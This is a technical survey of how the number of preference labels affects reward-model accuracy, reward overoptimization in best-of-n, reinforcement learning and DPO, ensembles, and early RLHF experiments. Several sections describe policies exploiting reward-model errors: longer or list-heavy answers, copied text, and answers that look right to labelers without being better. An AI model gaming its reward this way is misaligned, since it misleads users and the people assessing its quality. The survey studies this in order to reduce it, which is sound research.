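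Stiennon and colleagues reported that their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all their data, was approaching the accuracy of a single human. In their project, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. A model that follows the majority's preferences can predict a labeler's choice more accurately than one person can, so more labels may still help after a model matches one person.

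Some researchers try to learn more from each comparison by using the strength of the preference. Meta trained its reward models to leave a larger gap between the scores when the labeler had rated one answer much better, which improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on such pairs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers the strength from side information, such as how fast someone chose or how many annotators agreed. Since some people are faster than others, the method ranks comparisons only within a group, such as one person's choices, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. On synthetic data with simulated response times, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. The paper also reports that the method learned more from the same amount of data in a language task, where it inferred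 strength from annotator agreement.

### More labels can fail to help on a general benchmark

Shen and colleagues compared four public datasets ranging from about 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons:

- HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming data
- PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety
- votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots
- UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI annotator

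Reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters were trained on subsets of each dataset and tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset. The larger models gained less accuracy from each doubling of the training data. SafeRLHF showed the largest average gain, between 2.4% and 4.7% per doubling depending on the model. Models needed at least half of SafeRLHF to reach 95% of their full-dataset accuracy, but only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF.

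The HH-RLHF result fits the formula from 2022. Under that formula, cutting 80,000 comparisons to 8,000 lowers accuracy from 72% to 68.5%, which is 95% of the original figure. That ratio makes small datasets look better than they are, because random guessing is 50% accurate, which is already 69% of the original figure.

On RewardBench, by contrast, a general benchmark with comparisons on chat, reasoning and safety, adding more data did not improve the score for most datasets and most kinds of task, and sometimes lowered it. The choice of dataset mattered more. UltraFeedback gave the best results on ordinary chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety, regardless of the number of comparisons. In one case, a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF scored higher than one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. More labels from one source give a more precise estimate of what those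 labelers prefer in those conversations, which helps on a benchmark only to the extent that the benchmark rewards the same things.

Shen and colleagues also deliberately reversed some of the labels. They describe reward models as largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong, but with 30% reversed, their models kept only 78.9% to 95.4% of their best accuracy. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. If that model's best accuracy was around 70%, the reversed labels lowered it to about 55%, barely above guessing.

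A simple calculation shows why the damage was often mild. Suppose labelers prefer the better answer 80% of the time. Reversing 30% of the labels still leaves the better answer winning 62% of the time, so with enough data the model ranks the two answers correctly. The gap between their Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, and the reward models in the experiment did become less confident as the noise grew. The noise also raises the number of labels needed, because the better answer's lead over an even split falls from 30 points to 12, and detecting the smaller lead equally reliably takes at least six times as many labels.

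Shen and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and tried picking pairs whose two answers were dissimilar in content. This often helped the reward model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to those with a billion or more.

### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

Few organizations can afford to extend these curves by buying millions of labels. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead used votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave 15 million pairs. These pairs are only a substitute for preference labels, because the voters didn't have to compare the two answers.

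They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on a single pass through the pairs. Accuracy on held-out StackExchange pairs rose with both data and model size. To see whether this carried over, they measured the average logistic loss on test sets from elsewhere, which they sorted into three kinds:

- *Adversarial* tests pair a good answer with one that looks good but contains an error or misses the question. The loss on these fell steadily with more data for all three models.
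- *Objective* tests have answers that a program or an answer key can check, in areas such as mathematics, code and science. The 72-billion model improved on all of them as data grew, and the 1.5-billion model on none. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones.
- *Subjective* tests record the preferences of Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4. More data did not lower the loss for any of the models, and on some tests the loss rose.

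The loss can rise without the model ranking more pairs wrongly. If it scores the worse answer 1 point too high, the loss on that pair is 1.31, and if the gap grows to 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Still, a flat or rising loss on the subjective tests over millions of pairs counts against replacing human labels with forum votes, because those tests come closest to what human labels measure.

Wang and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is style. When the preferred StackExchange answer was the longer one, the model picked it 82% of the time very early in training. When the preferred answer was shorter, the model's accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so most of the training went into learning when a longer answer is not better. Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 often favour longer answers, and a model that has unlearned this preference may agree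 with them less often. Correcting for length and formatting put the 72-billion model ahead of the 7-billion one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still brought no improvement, and Wang and colleagues do not settle why.

Accuracy depended heavily on which forum the votes came from. When the same 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 800,000 pairs from each forum, its accuracy on Chatbot Arena preferences was 62.8% with StackExchange data, 60.2% with Quora data and 55.1% with Reddit data. If the slope of the 2022 formula applied here, closing the 7.7-point gap between Reddit and StackExchange would take about 170 times as much data.

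The forum votes proved more useful as preparation for learning from ordinary preference labels. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on three public datasets, starting either from a standard language model or from one that had already learned from the 15 million pairs. The smallest dataset, HelpSteer2, has about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators. The middle one is 100,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, so its labels are not human. The largest has about 800,000 comparisons and comes from a project called RLHFlow. For the 72-billion model, accuracy without and with the forum training was as follows, after correction for length and formatting:

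| Test | 7,000 labels | 100,000 labels | 800,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8% → 69.3% | 67.3% → 70.2% | 72.2% → 73.5% |
| Polished but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4% → 70.3% | 69.6% → 68.4% | 60.5% → 60.0% |

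The forum training helped most when labels were scarce. The largest gain in the table is 8.6 points, on code, which the paper reports as a 14% relative improvement. In every row, 7,000 labels with forum training beat 100,000 without it, but they did not beat 800,000 on human preferences, mathematics or code. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains on Chatbot Arena preferences were smaller: 1.6, 0.6 and 0.6 points for the three datasets.

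The three datasets differ in their prompts, answers and annotators, so comparing results across a row doesn't isolate the effect of the number of labels. In the harmlessness row, for example, the largest dataset gave the worst results by about 9 points. The table also doesn't show whether all 15 million pairs were necessary. When Wang and colleagues started from earlier stages of the forum training, they found much of the benefit after 5 million pairs. Beyond that point, results on the objective tests improved most consistently, while those on the subjective tests fluctuated.

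Some newer reward models appear to need far fewer examples because they judge answers against written criteria. *CDRRM* (2026) trains one model to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging answers, and another to apply it. The judging model improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training samples, then stayed level up to 20,000. The rubric-writing model's average score was 85.6 with 1,000 samples and 86.0 with 12,000. The paper's explanation is that explicit criteria make judging easier. A plateau on a benchmark could also mean that the remaining errors involve disputed or mislabelled pairs, which more training data would not fix.

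### What accuracy curves cannot show about policies

These curves measure accuracy on fixed sets of replies, while an optimized policy increasingly writes replies that the reward model scores highly. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they tested only on pairs where both replies had high scores, and it kept falling as they raised the cutoff. They explain that good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two replies with high scores tend to be closer together than two random ones. A reward model could therefore gain a percentage point of accuracy on the whole test set without getting better at the comparisons that matter late in policy training.

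A reward model can also be accurate on average and still make a mistake that a policy will exploit. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their reward models preferred the edited versions. The model with 6.7 billion parameters preferred them 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Training a policy on these scores therefore rewards it for writing longer summaries.

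Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score gaps. Doubling every score leaves each ranking unchanged but doubles the reward for moving towards better-scoring answers, while the KL penalty stays the same. Two reward models with identical accuracy curves can therefore move a policy different distances from its starting point.

Meta argued that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model translates directly into a better chat model. Its accuracy curve doesn't test this, because Meta did not train a separate policy for each point on the curve. Wang and colleagues came closer by using their reward models to choose the best of 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter language model and scoring the chosen answers on two benchmarks that use an AI judge. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, results peaked after 600,000 forum pairs on Alpaca Eval but kept improving until 10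 million on Arena Hard. Only Arena Hard's instructions to the judge call for concise answers, which may explain why data beyond 600,000 pairs helped only on that benchmark.

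## Overoptimization experiments with a simulated annotator

The main experiments use a simulated annotator, also called a gold model, because it would be far too expensive to collect enough human judgements to measure how far a policy can be optimized before its true quality falls.

### A reward model as the source of truth

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as their gold model. They generated pairs of answers with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons, set aside 10,000 for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting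 policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy gave that sentence a score of 0.90, compared with 0.23 for "A sponge", but the sentence's gold score was −0.34. Results for single prompts are jagged, and the curves become smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

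### The shape of the curve

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward, R, follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ from proxy to proxy and between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The team chose the best-of-n formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well when tested up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep slope.

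The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β. Putting this back into the formula gives a height of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper calls α/2β the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Halving β therefore doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. Since KL is the square of d, the KL divergence at the peak quadruples. With α = 1, the gains are:

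| KL (nats) | n | Gain if β = 0.25 | Gain if β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 2.00 |

A more robust reward model makes little difference when a developer picks the best of 6 answers, but a large difference when they pick the best of 22,000. With the more robust model, optimizing hard could raise gold reward instead of lowering it, although reaching the new peak would take an impractical 24 million samples.

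For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the decline after it is more gradual. KL values are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same gain. Each of its steps changes a policy that earlier steps have already changed, while best-of-n only chooses among the starting policy's outputs. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

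They also tried adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the policy's gold reward was no higher than that of a policy trained without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why noise alone does not make quality fall

A proxy trained on few labels makes random errors, and choosing the highest score favours answers whose errors happen to be positive. Gao and colleagues analyse a simple case, in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Answers with proxy score s then have an average gold score of

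s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the gold score and the proxy's noise have equal variance, half of any gain in proxy score is, on average, a gain in gold score. With a gold standard deviation of 1, the best of 16 answers by proxy score averages 2.5 on the proxy and 1.25 on the gold score. A perfect proxy would raise the gold average to 1.77. If the developer buys four times as many labels and this halves the typical error, as in the weighted-sum theory, the noise variance drops to a quarter and the gold average rises to 1.58.

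In this model the gold reward is lower than the proxy predicts but never declines, because the same fraction of the proxy's gain is real at every score. A developer could therefore keep increasing n without harm. Gold reward did decline in the experiments, so the proxy's errors there must have been of a different kind. One possibility is noise with occasional huge errors, such as the infinite lead a worthless answer got from a lucky label. Another is that the proxy inaccurately scores outputs unlike its training data, such as the 250-word summaries in the news-site example.

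Gao and colleagues expect unfamiliar outputs to be the main cause of the decline, and therefore of β. They link noise to α, which is lower than the proxy reward's slope because some of the optimization selects for errors. On this account, extra labels on the starting policy's outputs should reliably reduce the noise, but whether they also reduce errors on unfamiliar outputs depends on how well the reward model generalizes.

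### More labels, and the threshold near 2,000

With a proxy of 12 million parameters, more labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization under both methods. However, α and β changed less regularly with the number of labels than with proxy size, and Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the effect of labels.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Their loss stayed close to 0.693, the loss from guessing, and optimizing against them brought little gold reward. Above that threshold all the proxies improved, the larger ones generally faster. The larger proxies did not pass the threshold much earlier, though one might expect them to need fewer examples. Gao and colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this finding, so it may be a quirk of their setup.

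A small dataset also means few training steps, which could itself explain the poor results. To check, the team trained proxies on 2,000 comparisons for four passes, so that they took as many steps as proxies trained once on 8,000:

| Training data | Validation loss | Improvement on guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
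| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Extra training passes over the same labels did not change the gold score after optimization, while extra comparisons raised it substantially. The proxies lacked information about the gold model's preferences, which more training on the same labels could not supply.

Gao and colleagues also hypothesized that two proxies with the same validation loss should withstand optimization equally well, whether the low loss comes from more labels or a bigger model. If so, a developer could predict robustness from a quick test on held-out pairs. The team plotted validation loss against the gold score of the best of 1,000 answers and found what they call weak evidence for the hypothesis.

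### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

In 2026, Aouad and colleagues looked for the missing formula using much more capable models. Their gold model was a Llama reward model with 70 billion parameters. The policy and the proxies came from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the policy generated 600 answers, which the team divided into 300 pairs. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs.

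To test a proxy, the researchers used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, tried best-of-n sampling with values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward across those values. They repeated the test with *exponential tilting*, which picks an answer at random with probability proportional to e raised to a multiple of its proxy score. This approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so the experiment involved no policy training.

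Their theorem says that the attainable gain grows no faster than the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They fitted a curve of the form a + b√(log M) to the peak rewards and compared it with curves that use log M, √M or M instead. The table shows the share of the variation in peak reward that each curve explains (R²) in four of their ten settings:

| Proxy, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
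|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but barely distinguish √(log M) from log M. With the smallest proxy, statistical tests found no significant difference between these two curves in any setting, and log M fitted the noisy labels slightly better. With exact labels, the tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies.

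The curves √(log M) and log M are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. If they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. Even at 30 million comparisons they would not be far apart, with a further gain of 59% of the rise already seen under √(log M) and 74% under log M. The choice between them makes little difference to someone deciding how many labels to buy. Under either curve, each of the roughly nine doublings from 600 to 300,000 comparisons adds about a ninth of the total gain. Reward model accuracy on human labels rose similarly, by about a point per doubling.

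A good fit also supports the theorem less than it seems to. Both a and b are free parameters, so the fit tests only the shape of the curve. And the growth itself came from the proxies' ability to generalize to new prompts, which the theorem leaves out.

Aouad and colleagues drew each noisy label at random, using Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from the gold model's scores. This reversed 33.6% of the labels. The √(log M) curve then explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, compared with 97.0% to 99.2% for exact labels. The team suggests that noisy labels need larger datasets before the predicted pattern becomes clear.

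Each prompt in this experiment had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. A dataset of 2,000 comparisons covers only about seven prompts, whereas a company that buys 2,000 labels would normally spread them over hundreds of prompts or more. The curve therefore combines the value of extra labels with the value of extra prompts, and it may understate what a small but varied set of labels can do. The number of training steps also rose with M. Each step used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one weight update and the largest allowed 500. The experiment had no control like the four-pass one from 2022.

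### Does the threshold return, and does the best n grow?

Aouad and colleagues do not report a threshold near 2,000 comparisons, and their results for the smallest proxy make one unlikely. They spaced its ten training sets evenly in √(log M), which puts about three of them at or below 2,000. If the gain had stayed flat over those three and then risen in a straight line, the fit would have had an R² of about 0.96, not 0.992. The fits with noisy labels or with the 4-billion proxy are too loose to exclude such a flat stretch. Newer language models may need fewer examples before they start to learn a preference.

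The theory makes a sharper prediction about n. Under it, the KL budget should increase in step with log M. For best-of-n, KL is close to log n − 1, so the best n should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Over the range of this experiment, it should rise 500-fold, for example from 16 to 8,000. The experiment was just large enough to show such a rise, since n went up to 8,192. But Aouad and colleagues fitted formulas to the height of the peak, not to the n at which it occurs, and they plotted full curves for only four of the label counts, so proportional growth remains a prediction.

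*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) provides evidence that overoptimization at least starts earlier with fewer labels. A proxy trained on 20,000 relabelled comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions and preferences, was less accurate than one trained on the larger UltraFeedback dataset, and gold reward began to fall sooner with the smaller dataset. The two datasets also differ in content, so size may not be the only cause.

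The choice of n matters because, as *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves, best-of-n with an imperfect reward model overoptimizes when n is large. The paper proposes a pessimistic selection method whose answers do not get worse as the number of samples grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that best-of-n with a properly tuned n is as good as any method can be if the aim is to win comparisons against the starting policy. They agree that it can still overoptimize, and they offer a variant that provably avoids this. Aouad and colleagues could tune n because they had gold scores for every test answer. A developer with human labelers would have to pay for new labels to do the same.

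### Labels on the current policy's outputs

If proxies fail on unfamiliar outputs, labelling the optimized policy's outputs should help more than labelling more of the starting policy's. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that splitting a distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold reward by βd log k, if α and β stay the same and the rounds' distances sum to d.

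In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 and 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice and the gold model labelled the pairs. After one round, gold reward collapsed and became negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its start. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive at such distances, even when the team trained the proxy on only the newest 1,000 labels. Since the first-round proxy had the same number of labels, the improvement came from what the new labels covered.

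Pooling the labels from all four rounds worked even better, especially between 50 and 200 nats, so both coverage and quantity mattered. Progress slowed after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth despite everything the team tried.

Restarting each round from the original policy gave the best results, a departure from the 2022 formula's assumptions. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, overoptimized policies had already lost most of the variety in their outputs, and a better reward model did not help them recover. Their average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds.

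### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO shows the same rise and fall, although it has no proxy score to maximize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic loss with other functions. For each method they tried seven values of β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They then used GPT-4 to measure how often the policy's summaries beat the human-written ones in the dataset.

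Win rates first rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the initial policy. Under the same settings, the smallest policy moved furthest and overoptimized almost at once, while the largest policy hardly overoptimized when trained with IPO. The 2022 formula of Gao and colleagues for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fit about equally well, so the data are not enough to choose between the two.

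When the constraint keeping the policy close to its starting point was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after training on a quarter of the data. The policies had not seen the remaining labels before, so repeated data cannot explain the decline. In DPO, training on each new batch of labels gives the policy more information but also moves it further from its starting point. A developer who adds labels without strengthening the constraint or stopping earlier may therefore end up with a worse policy. With a separate reward model, a developer can train the reward model on all the labels and then decide how far to optimize the policy against it.

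Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to datasets covering only a small share of possible answers, as Song and colleagues did in their proof about DPO. They demonstrated it in a toy environment where a policy makes a few choices in sequence and the data contain a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the data and made the two labelled sequences less likely. Correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimization on the summaries, and may have made it worse.

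*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared training on a fixed dataset with training on samples from the current policy, using four preference datasets. Both eventually overoptimized, but training on current samples reached higher peak performance on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests that the fixed-data methods do worse because they restrain the policy only on outputs in the dataset, and proposes reweighting those outputs.

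In controlled experiments, Zhang (2026, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*) found that the separate preference model used in iterative DPO is a key factor in its advantage. Zhang's method trains such a model and then transfers its preferences to the policy without further rounds. It performed about as well as iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. This suggests that plain DPO doesn't use all the information in a fixed set of labels.

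### Ensembles of reward models

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained on the same labels with different random seeds. Their scores should be similar for outputs whose reward the labels are enough to determine. The scores may differ for other outputs, and a cautious policy can avoid the outputs where they do. This is a practical version of pessimism for neural networks, whose uncertainty is hard to calculate directly.

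Suppose the five members of a reward model ensemble score a strange answer at 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and all score an ordinary answer at 0.8. The strange answer has the higher mean, 1.0. *Worst-case optimization* uses the lowest score, which is 0.4 for the strange answer and 0.8 for the ordinary one. *Uncertainty-weighted optimization* subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of 0.5, the strange answer drops to about 0.5 while the ordinary answer stays at 0.8, so both methods choose the ordinary answer.

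Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained five proxies at a time on data from 46,000 prompts, and in one version they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Best-of-n with either of the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization for n up to 12,500, whether or not labels were reversed. Taking the mean also prevented overoptimization when the labels were clean, but not when 25% were reversed.

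At the largest n, ensembles improved gold reward over single proxies by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. If the single proxies' gold reward had already peaked at a smaller n, using that n would have achieved part of this gain without an ensemble.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty of 0.01. This penalty did not noticeably reduce performance. With noisy labels, a single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and the policy then improved much less. An ensemble of four members gave most of the benefit, and a fifth member added little.

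The team also varied the number of training labels, with 25% of them reversed. Ensembles improved the result beyond what more data achieved alone, so a developer can benefit from using both. An ensemble requires more computation because every member has to score every output. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation by giving one model three separate final layers, which reached a gold reward similar to that of three full models.

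Ensembles looked less effective on human labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and on the Reddit summary comparisons. Unlike Coste and colleagues, they trained the underlying language models from scratch, using five different random seeds at each size, and then made five reward models from each language model.

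At each size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. On the summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models built on different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. The models thus differed widely on the outputs that optimization selects despite their similar held-out accuracy, which is a reason for caution about judging robustness by validation loss.

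In best-of-n selection of summaries, single reward models of the largest size gave an average win rate of 85.3% against the starting policy. Ensembles of five reward models built on the same language model raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles of five built on different language models raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles built on different language models also led to overoptimization least often, but they did not eliminate it.

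All the ensemble members shared the remaining failures. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, compared with about half of the policy's answers after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. They also copied far more of the original post. No member gave these outputs low scores, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same way.

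These results are consistent because the errors have different sources. Randomly reversed labels have no pattern, so models fit them differently and the errors show up as disagreement. But a slight human preference for longer answers is a pattern that every model can learn. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists several such biases in current reward models, including a preference for answers that agree with the user. Adding ensemble members does not correct these biases, because it adds no labels that separate the biased feature from true quality.

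Wolf and colleagues likewise found that combining the reward models from successive rounds worked less well than pooling the labels when the proxies were small. With the larger proxies, ensembles came close to the pooled result by the fourth round.

### What the simulation leaves out

A gold model is itself a reward model trained on a limited number of human labels, and it can also be wrong about unusual outputs. For the riddle about holes and water, the answer the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 described a pothole. The gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the experiment counted it as an improvement even though few people would consider it a better answer.

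If the gold model and the proxy make similar mistakes, the experiment will miss some of the overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this: they found less overoptimization when they judged policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies than when they used a separate language model that had never seen those data. Gao and colleagues, whose gold model and proxies were all versions of GPT-3, list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to people. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by taking the gold model and the proxies from different model families.

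Human inconsistency also affects the curves. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) built a cheap simulated annotator by prompting GPT-4. It agreed with human labelers 65% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another, but it gave misleading results about overoptimization. *AlpacaFarm* reproduced the human-label results only after combining 13 simulated annotators, based on different models and prompts, and reversing 25% of the labels at random. Matching the average agreement rate was not enough because a single consistent annotator lacks the variability of a group of people. This is a reason to give the noisy-label results more weight than the exact-label ones, even though exact labels give neater curves.

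Random reversals are still a crude imitation of people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that people's labels shift systematically with their state while judging, whereas a gold model's judgments stay the same over time. For example, if tired labelers came to prefer shorter answers, more labels from long shifts would strengthen that preference in the reward model.

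The simulation also treats the labels as correct by definition. People sometimes choose an answer because it looks right, and would change their minds if they checked it. A policy can then get better at producing answers that labelers choose while moving away from what they wanted. Gao and colleagues call this additional source of overoptimization the main thing their experiment does not capture. More labels of the same kind would not reduce it, since they would only help the proxy predict the mistaken choices more accurately.

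## Policies trained on few or many labels, and what accuracy predicts about them

Few researchers have measured how a policy's quality depends on the number of human labels, because each number tested needs its own labels, training run and human evaluation. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2019 and used models far weaker than today's.

### Hundreds of labels for robots, thousands for games

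In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without letting the agents see the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. The hidden score served as the gold reward, so the team could compare each agent with one trained directly on that score.

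On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels from a program that always preferred the higher-scoring clip, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credited behaviour that usually leads to a reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. These small label counts fit the theory for weighted sums. The true rewards in these tasks are simple functions of distances, positions and velocities, so a label on one clip also gives information about many others.

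The games were harder, but with 3,300 program-generated labels, agents matched or came close to those trained directly on the game's reward in BeamRider and Pong. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never matched them. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels per game often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer program-generated labels. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

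In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games with four different numbers of preference labels, from about 1,100 to 6,800. A program supplied most of the labels. Some agents started by imitating recordings of an expert player, and even with the fewest labels, these agents outperformed agents trained only by imitation in six of the nine games.

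Without the recordings, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye at any label count. Random exploration rarely reaches a reward in these games, and a labeler cannot reward behaviour that never appears in the clips. On Q*bert, an agent with the recordings and 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no recordings.

### 5,000 labels for style, 60,000 for summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labelers picked the best of four outputs, so each label implies three pairwise preferences.

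In two of the tasks, the policy continued passages from books, in a cheerful style for one task and a vividly descriptive style for the other. People preferred the continuations from a policy trained on 5,000 labels to the original model's for 88% of passages in the cheerful task and 86% in the descriptive one. Training on 20,000 labels made almost no difference, as people preferred that policy to the 5,000-label one for 52% and 53% of passages. Quality dropped only with fewer than 5,000 labels.

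The same team also ran the cheerful-text task with a simulated annotator, a program that scores how positive a text is. A smaller policy needed 20,000 to 60,000 simulated labels to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the program's scores. An exact score captures improvements that people comparing short passages may miss, so the apparent plateau at 5,000 human labels could partly reflect human comparisons too coarse to detect further gains.

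Summaries gave a much less regular picture. The team trained policies on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels, then asked people to compare the results on 1,024 texts:

| Comparison | First policy preferred, Reddit posts | First policy preferred, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 labels against 30,000 | 40% | 62% |
| 60,000 labels against 15,000 | 79% | 47% |
| 60,000 labels gathered during training against 60,000 gathered beforehand | 64% | 65% |

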